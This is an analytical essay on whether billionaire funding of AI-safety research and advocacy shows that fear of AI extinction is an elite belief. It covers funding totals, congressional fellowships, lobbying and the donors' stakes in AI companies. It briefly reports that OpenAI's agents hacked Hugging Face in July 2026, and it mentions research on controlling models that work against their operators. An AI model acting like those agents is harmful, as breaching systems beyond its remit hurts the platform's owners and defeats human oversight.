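# Billionaire funding of AI safety advocacy as evidence that fear of AI doom is an elite belief

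## The donors, the sums and the charge of elite belief

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A few very rich people from the technology industry, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, have paid for much of the research and campaigning on that risk. Critics on the left and the right take this as evidence that fear of AI doom is an elite belief, which rich people's money has spread to the less affluent. Donors and grantees answer that the donors give because they already believe in the danger, and that a list of funders cannot show whether the danger is real.

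In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He pointed to the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has spent years tracing who pays the groups that warn of extinction. What she counts matters because the best-known sums in this argument are hers.

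### Three fortunes

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and most of his wealth comes from his shares in it. He and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, give mainly through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt ranks it as "by far" the largest donor in the field. AI is only part of what it does. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, an evaluator that directs money mostly to health charities in poor countries, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to research global health and was a bit sceptical of the attention to AI, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

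Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Salon (2024) calls him an "almost-billionaire" and counts him among the biggest backers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Like part of that movement, Tallinn gives priority to existential risk, and he has called advanced AI "by far the biggest risk" of the century. Much of his funding goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders rates applicants and an algorithm turns the ratings into proposed grants.

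Buterin co-created Ethereum, a blockchain network whose currency made him rich in his twenties. His largest contribution was a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Tallinn is one of FLI's five co-founders.

### What the money buys

A large share of the money goes to technical research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend and detecting when they don't. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 post about its grants, lists $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. This is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. The post also lists an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, for an institute to bring top mathematicians into the field. Coefficient approved that grant twelve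 days after the first conversation.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of a model that may be working against its operators, gets more than $70 million over two years. When OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Whether or not one shares the beliefs behind it, this work is very different from a publicity campaign.

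Policy research is closer to politics. Epoch AI collects data on how fast AI is advancing, which officials and journalists can use regardless of their views on extinction risk. Coefficient is renewing its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years, and has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its own AI policy work in Washington.

Some of the money went to public campaigning. Two open letters brought the idea of extinction by AI into the news in 2023, and Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year by Weiss-Blatt, traces the funding behind each. FLI organised the first, in March, to ask laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. The second, which compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, came from the Center for AI Safety. By her account, the center got over 90 percent of its funds from Open Philanthropy. A smaller grant was clearly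 for advocacy rather than laboratory research. Weiss-Blatt (2026) reports in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that FLI gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, the organisation of the technology critic Tristan Harris, for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk.

For most of the past decade, AI safety advocates addressed a narrow audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes wealthy technology donors putting hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. According to the newspaper, this funding also produced a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Advocates later turned to the general public. The campaign group ControlAI now pays YouTube creators, and a SciShow episode it sponsored drew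 1.8 million views.

### Nearly three billion dollars

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total in AI Panic, under the title "Nearly $3 Billion". The total is $2.879 billion, divided into five parts.

| Funding body | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $2,034 million | 71% |
| FLI and its affiliates | $486.2 million | 17% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | 7.5% |
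| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4 million | 4% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | 1% |

Most billionaire funding of AI safety comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Their grantmaker, Coefficient, accounts for more than two thirds of the sum, so changes in its giving largely determine changes in the total.

The time frame also matters most for that line. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its commitments in August 2026 alone, at $352 million, slightly exceeded those for all of 2025. Weiss-Blatt's total includes the billion for 2026, part of which was still a forecast when she published. Without it, the total is below $1.9 billion. If her Coefficient line also follows the funder's own figures for 2024 and 2025,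 only about half a billion of that line is left for all the years before 2024. By this arithmetic, funding was much smaller than the headline total suggests during the years when extinction by AI went from a fringe worry to a front-page story.

A grant commitment may take years to pay. Coefficient's post puts its grant to Epoch AI at $68 million over three years, while Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total and presumably the first instalment. Counting the full commitment would therefore give three times the figure that counting this payment would. Weiss-Blatt's total adds commitments for the current year to grants that recipients spent long ago.

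The FLI line includes transfers between affiliated bodies, which the records list as grants even though no researcher or campaigner has yet received the money. If the receiving body then makes grants from it, a careless reader may count the same money twice. These transfers show who controls the money, but they are a poor measure of how much advocacy it has paid for.

Some of the remaining money is only loosely connected to fear of extinction. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave around $30 million in 2025, works on conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry. It has funded a New York University programme on minds, ethics and policy. Schmidt Sciences belongs to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, who are not among the three donors in the usual story. The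 five lines also omit the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, although the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to the field's grantmakers, includes it and its programme on AI resilience. The total therefore includes some money it should leave out and leaves out some it should include, but both errors are small compared with the Coefficient line.

Nobody appears to have worked out how much of the $2.879 billion funds advocacy. Coefficient's post gives amounts for four grants, to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman's institute. They total about $308 million, and all of them go to research organisations. But Coefficient chose those examples for a public announcement, so they may not represent the whole. Research and advocacy are also hard to separate. The Center for AI Safety does research and also launched the extinction statement, and a general grant to an organisation like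 that funds both. A course that trains safety researchers will persuade some of its students that the danger is real, and a critic can fairly call that advocacy. Still, at least several hundred million dollars of the total pays people to study AI systems, so it would be wrong to call the entire sum "propaganda money", the phrase Sacks used.

### The earlier totals

At the end of 2023, Weiss-Blatt first put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. According to Techdirt, she compiled the figure from effective altruist organisations' websites and two public databases of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. She sensibly left out money for more immediate problems such as privacy, fairness, disinformation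 and effects on jobs, since the question was who funds fear of extinction.

A later summary reached $883 million. In a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves, she wrote that neither this summary nor the earlier one had included FLI's $665 million. She corrected the earlier total to about $1.1 billion and the later one to about $1.5 billion. These corrections are the source of the "more than $1 billion" that Roytburg and Sacks repeated in 2025.

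In the 2023 article, Weiss-Blatt had named Elon Musk as the source of nearly 90 percent of FLI's funds. That share cannot be right for the organisation's whole history if FLI also received $665 million in cryptocurrency from Buterin, one of the largest gifts the field has ever had, which Weiss-Blatt had missed. The correction is a reason to be cautious about any single total, high or low, because the gaps in the public data are big enough to double it.

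The three headline figures also do not form a series, because Weiss-Blatt changed what she was measuring. Part of the rise from half a billion dollars to over one billion and then nearly three billion is real. Coefficient expects to commit about twice as much in 2026 as her first count found for the whole decade to 2023. But the increase from the first figure to the second came largely from adding one old gift. The latest total lists FLI and its affiliates at $486.2 million, well under the $665 million she had added before, and has no separate line for FTX.

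### What would make it a luxury belief

Even if the largest total is exactly right, it shows only who paid, and the charge of elite belief is about who believes. The best-known theory of beliefs that belong to the rich comes from Rob Henderson, a writer who studied psychology at Cambridge. In *Thorstein Veblen’s Theory of the Leisure Class*, he defines luxury beliefs as opinions that raise the standing of rich people "at very little cost" to them but harm people in the lower class. The idea updates the work of Veblen, an economist who argued in 1899 that the wealthy buy conspicuous things to display their rank. Henderson thinks expensive goods have become too common to signal rank, so the rich now use opinions instead.

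Henderson's favourite example of a luxury belief is the slogan "defund the police". In an interview, City Journal's *Status Anxiety and Social Class*, he cites a 2020 survey in which the wealthiest Americans supported it most and the poor least. The example illustrates three conditions for a luxury belief: the affluent hold it more than other people do, holding it raises their standing with their peers, and other people suffer the consequences, in this case people in poor neighbourhoods when murders rose. Henderson has since stressed that the believer is "sheltered from the consequences", as quoted in Persuasion's *Luxury Beliefs Are Real*. *Yet Another Critique of Luxury Beliefs* objects that the definition is vague enough for people to apply it only to opinions they already dislike, which is a good reason to insist on all three conditions.

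No prominent critic seems to have applied Henderson's label to fear of AI doom. Sacks speaks of propaganda, and Weiss-Blatt of a top-down movement. Those claims are about how a belief spreads, and Henderson's definition doesn't require anyone to fund that spread.

Henderson's label would fit awkwardly, because the rich would not be sheltered from extinction. Any special harm to poorer people would have to come from efforts to prevent it, through slower growth or later medical advances if governments hold AI back, or from money that could have gone elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the last of these complaints in 2023, without using Henderson's term. He said the half-billion dollars spent on AI risk could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, or one for every $5,000. This is a serious objection to the spending, but it is weaker as a charge of indifference to the poor, at least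 against Moskovitz and Tuna, whose grantmaker promised GiveWell $1 billion in the same year that it expected to commit about that much to AI safety. Pinker could reply that the AI safety money could have gone to GiveWell too.

Funding records are far more relevant to some of Henderson's three conditions than to others, and most relevant to status. A decade of grants created fellowships, institutes and posts close to people in power, and a belief that helps people get into them may well bring prestige, though a salary for doing research is not the same as the admiration of one's peers. The records bear only indirectly on whether the belief harms people with less, because a critic would have to show that the money led to a policy and that the policy hurt them.

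The grants are nearly useless as evidence of who holds the belief. They come from three donors, so they don't show what other rich people or poorer people think. Weiss-Blatt herself describes a volunteer protest group, Stop AI, that had no wealthy donor and whose two central organisers had worked as a jeweller and a DoorDash driver. If the money does spread the fear, as the critics say, that counts against calling it an elite belief, because each viewer whom a sponsored video persuades makes it a little more common among people who are not rich.

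## The critics' case: influence bought from the top

The critics' best evidence involves much smaller sums than the headline totals. On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of fellows who worked on AI policy while Moskovitz's grantmaker paid their salaries. Bordelon (2023) counted more than a dozen of them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Many later versions of the charge, from left and right, draw on his article.

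### The fellows and the think tanks

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022", as Bordelon put it. That year Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first cohort. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

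The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 makes this legal by letting nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the federal government. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, then talk to offices that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows earned $105,000, far less than an AI company would pay them.

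Open Philanthropy gave much more to think tanks. It gave RAND, which has long-standing ties to the US military, $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on "potential risks from advanced AI" and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Before joining RAND, Matheny was founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and then oversaw technology policy in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding, including $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. Both think tanks told Bordelon that donors have no say in their findings.

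### The objections and the answers

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the network's efforts to focus Congress on extinction. She feared that lawmakers would neglect the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI systems already cause. She called the focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained that Congress might not deal with both kinds of harm because its attention to technology is so short that people in the field feel "we get one shot".

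Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the organization funds many AI policy groups "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". RAND's spokesman said analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Analysts surely can, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, gave him some support in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico report from the end of 2023, saying that very few people were pressing him to regulate biased facial recognition. Still, neither article names a bill on bias or privacy that failed because lawmakers focused on extinction risk instead.

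Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft laws from which its backers might gain. He described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is loose, since Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, though Moskovitz had invested in one. But Stretton's rule applies whether or not a funder stands to make money, because a funder with strong opinions about AI law has a policy interest in it.

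Zwetsloot replied that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies through it. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. But Open Philanthropy's own website listed "drafting legislation" among the things fellows would do, and Stretton thinks fellows shouldn't do that.

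Zwetsloot also said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placement. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that candidates could include people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023 Horizon's fellowship page no longer had this language.

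The document doesn't show that anyone turned away a sceptic, and Zwetsloot's denial may be accurate for the programme he was running in 2023. But at the outset the funder was looking for, among others, people who shared its concerns. Such an invitation affects who applies, even if nobody later asks applicants what they believe.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the lack of disclosure. He thought paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress. Levine replied that the two organisations are separate, and that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they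 could set up their own legal entity.

Horizon's website listed its fellows and where they worked, and Bordelon took some of his facts from it. Lazzaro (2023) therefore overstated the programme's secrecy in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, which told Fortune's readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". But the critics were right to complain about disclosure. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

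### Fellows on company money

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on six more AI fellows in the Senate. They came through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the programme's funding. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had proposed the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner and then written to friends who ran the companies. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the six.

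Stretton objected again, comparing the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. AAAS answered much as Horizon had, saying the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. Horizon itself had given the programme $150,000, and Zwetsloot cited the "urgent" need for AI talent in Congress as the reason. A suspicious reader will see the grant as an alliance with industry, but it also fits Horizon's description of itself as a group that wants more technical people in government, whoever pays for them.

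Outside money pays for a good deal of technical expertise in Congress. AAAS placed more than 270 other scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year, mostly with money from government, foundations and nonprofits. TechCongress, a fellowship that no longer takes corporate money, had sent nearly 100 people to Congress since its founding in 2015. Its founder blames the shortage of expertise there partly on tight staff budgets and partly on the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers. The Horizon fellows are therefore poor evidence of a method peculiar to people who fear extinction, though this doesn't answer Stretton, who would presumably apply his rule to everyone.

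The safety groups spent far less on lobbying than the technology industry did. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year, according to Bordelon in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. By Lazzaro's figures, five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, though this covered all subjects, not just AI. Technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Quartz. The Politico report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes how a campaign led by IBM and Meta got key lawmakers to drop some of their more worried rhetoric.

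The companies also pay for access in less formal ways. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. In 2023 Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favour. He may have been right about fellows, but the companies had a large advantage in lobbying.

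### Horizon since 2023

The Horizon fellowship continued after the bad publicity. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists it among dozens of programmes. In the summer of 2026 it was recruiting its 2027 cohort and had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Tax filings partly answer the question Zwetsloot left open. Grantable's summary of them, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Their true share may be higher, because another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy individuals.

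Horizon has also become harder to place politically. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has taken fellows too. The newspaper's main concern is export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour. One fellow supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. Banks's office would not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. But many Republicans want to keep chips from China for military reasons, and Banks had little need of a fellow to persuade him.

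Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* profile lists Michael Kratsios as a board member in its 2023 data. Kratsios is now President Trump's science adviser and co-chairs the president's council on science and technology with David Sacks, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). If Horizon is part of what Sacks calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", then his co-chair was also part of it, at least on paper.

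### How the charge spread

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, brought Bordelon's findings to the political right. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Politico repeatedly and demanded that RAND explain its part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

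Cruz used the same facts as Raji for nearly the opposite purpose. Raji worried that Congress would do too little about misinformation and bias, while Cruz worried that officials would use AI rules to police speech in the name of fighting misinformation, and he mocked the order's safety standards as "woke". The donors' critics on the left and right agree about the funders but would be unhappy with each other's laws. Those on the left mostly fear that talk of extinction will produce the wrong regulation or be used to avoid regulation altogether, while those on the right mostly fear regulation itself.

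In November 2025 both Weiss-Blatt and Sacks broadened the charge. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organisations and concluded that the "inflated ecosystem" is not "a grassroots movement. It's a top down one", as Roytburg reports. Sacks extended the charge to the public's distrust of AI, citing a poll that compared Americans with Chinese people. A map of the organisations' funding is decent evidence for Weiss-Blatt's claim, but not for Sacks's, which is about public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that the groups are "more fragmented and less sinister" than the critics make out. Groups can share donors and vocabulary without taking orders from anyone.

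Sacks is a venture capitalist who has long argued for light regulation, so he is not a neutral witness. By May 2026 he had left his White House post, and he and Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Kahn adds that much of Trump's movement wants AI regulated, so Sacks speaks for only one wing of the right.

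In September 2026, senior officials also criticized effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, called its ideology "dangerous". None of these remarks mentions donors. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics see the attacks as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

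Forlini also cites a 2024 survey in which about 69 percent of effective altruists were male and 75 percent white. Most are young and highly educated, which makes them easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. In 2023, Politico had found similar suspicion of them on the left, particularly among Black lawmakers who worried about harm from existing AI systems. Senator Cory Booker said the field does not often select "for diversity of America". These demographic criticisms are the closest the critics come to describing who holds the belief, rather than who pays to spread it. But they describe only one movement, and people outside it can fear AI too.

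On the left, the most careful complaint came from Josh Marshall, founder of the news site Talking Points Memo. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published there in October 2026, he observed that effective altruists and thinkers close to them are everywhere among both the people building AI and those sounding the alarm. A friend then sent him a RAND report as a more respectable source. In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, also published on the site, Marshall describes how its footnotes led overwhelmingly back to the circle he had wanted to get away from: Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and the institutes around them.

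Marshall thinks government should oversee AI much as it oversees munitions, and he liked the report's proposals. He did not conclude that the danger is imaginary, but he no longer knew whom to believe. His point is a good one, because anyone who treats RAND and Bostrom as independent authorities may be counting one opinion twice. However, for years few people outside that circle wrote about extinction by AI, so an honest researcher would have cited many of the same sources.

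Other attacks that month were blunter. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an article in the left-leaning New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. From the right, Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to exploit the Hugging Face hack. He relies heavily on past jobs, shared funders and political donations, and even cites the Effective Altruism Forum account that one organiser of an open letter has had since 2015. These links show that the people involved move in the same circles, but Wang's allegation requires evidence that they planned something.

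### Three different inferences

The critics conclude from this record that the money buys hidden influence, that it serves the donors' own interests, and that it manufactured the concern about AI. They often treat these three claims as one, although any of them could be true without the others.

The critics' claim of hidden influence has the most evidence. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of another billionaire's policy network. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said he asked this because the plan was not final. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pushed staff to present problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale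 biological threats began long before the first of those grants. Other researchers would criticise the funders only anonymously, because they feared losing funding. If that fear is common, the funders' influence extends well beyond the people whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid.

It is harder to show that the money changed a policy. The clearest candidate is Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny brought from CSET into the Biden White House, where he helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that was true of Buchanan, the money did not change his mind, but it may have helped put him in a position to act on his opinions, which is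 still a form of power that few people without a fortune have.

Whether the donors profit is a separate question, which a list of fellows cannot settle. A critic would have to show that the policies the donors favour make them richer, and the two sides dispute whether licensing would help or burden the leading AI companies. Connell, though critical, told Politico that these are "people who firmly believe that they're doing good", but sincere people can also buy influence.

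To show that the money created the concern, a critic would need to know what people would have believed without it, which is hard to establish even for one congressman, Ted Lieu. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. By 2024, as industry lobbyists gained influence, he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. Then on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as his reason. Wang points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign. But the safety donors were giving money throughout those years, including when Lieu grew less worried.

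## The funders' answer: conviction, not profit or control

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy called it "misguided" to think that he, his funders or their grantees had financial motives. Critics had good reason to ask about those motives, though, because two of the three main donors owned part of a leading AI company.

### The shares in Anthropic

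In May 2021 Anthropic, a new company led by siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn put in $25 million, according to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, and had been an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. He also joined Anthropic's next round, which Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led.

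Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". In 2025 he transferred his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes the recipient as a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Someone who hoped to get richer from Anthropic would have kept the shares. Coacci also reports that by November 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $600 million that year.

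The transfer removes Moskovitz's personal profit but leaves a conflict of interest, because his charity will have more to spend if Anthropic does well. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he said he was also a board observer at Anthropic, which normally means attending meetings without a vote. He worried that work on making AI more capable, and even some safety research, might make it more dangerous. He called this a "super real tension" and said he did not feel "super resolved" about it.

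Tallinn does not appear to have announced a similar transfer. His policy, roughly, is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic would have found venture capital without him, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world will need his giving most if AI advances quickly. The first argument is plausible, since other companies founded by former OpenAI staff raised money easily. But Tallinn concedes that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit, which ordinary venture capital could not have done as well. At least one other person declined Anthropic's invitation to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of another AI laboratory.

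Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Salon article, thinks people who fear extinction have done more than anyone else to speed up the race to build advanced AI. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. This is more damaging than a charge of greed, because it could be true even if Tallinn gave away every dollar he made. But it also assumes that the donors mean what they say. Torres explains that they expect somebody to build advanced AI eventually and think it had better be them.

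### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI a $30 million grant, paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy got no shares for the money. It did get a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and help oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for its grant to OpenAI "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. This is a convincing defence against the charge of seeking profit but no defence against the charge of seeking control, because influence over an AI company was the reason for the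 grant.

The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky later married her. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures with its grants and removed most of the old ones from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to check later grants for similar conflicts of interest.

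The ties to Anthropic grew closer. By 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Levine said he had no financial interest in the company. Jason Matheny of RAND had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, and RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

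OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and the two companies shared a board member. These connections mean that the donors' staff were judging companies run by their friends, relatives and business partners, but they don't show that anyone acted for money.

### Who would gain from licences

The dispute over profit was sharpest on government licences for advanced AI. Deborah Raji told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine said nearly the opposite, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and wouldn't need a licence.

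Anyone can check part of Levine's claim by reading a bill. If the bill applies only above some level of computing power or capability, and only a few large companies exceed that level, everyone else is exempt at first. The exempt companies might then gain ground, but that is a prediction, as is Raji's claim that the leaders would become harder to displace. Testing either prediction would require data on prices and new entrants after a licensing law took effect, and Congress has not passed one.

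The two claims could also both be true, for different kinds of start-up. Rules that burden OpenAI might well benefit a start-up that sells small models, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI has to build a frontier model, and would then need a licence too, with less money for lawyers and testing. Raji is right about the second kind, which Levine's answer doesn't address. Politico also reported that many AI experts disputed Levine's view.

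None of this establishes why the donors' grantees favoured licences. Altman had urged Congress to adopt them, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in a June 2023 social media post because the idea "looks like picking winners". So if Moskovitz wanted licences to raise the value of his Anthropic shares, he wanted a policy that one of the company's founders opposed. One post is weak evidence of Anthropic's interests, but it counts against a simple profit motive.

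### Safety money from AI fortunes

A newer version of the complaint doesn't depend on anyone's private gain. In September 2026 Coefficient's Alexander Berger told Smith that AI wealth could soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spend a tenth of that each year, they will spend $37 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation does.

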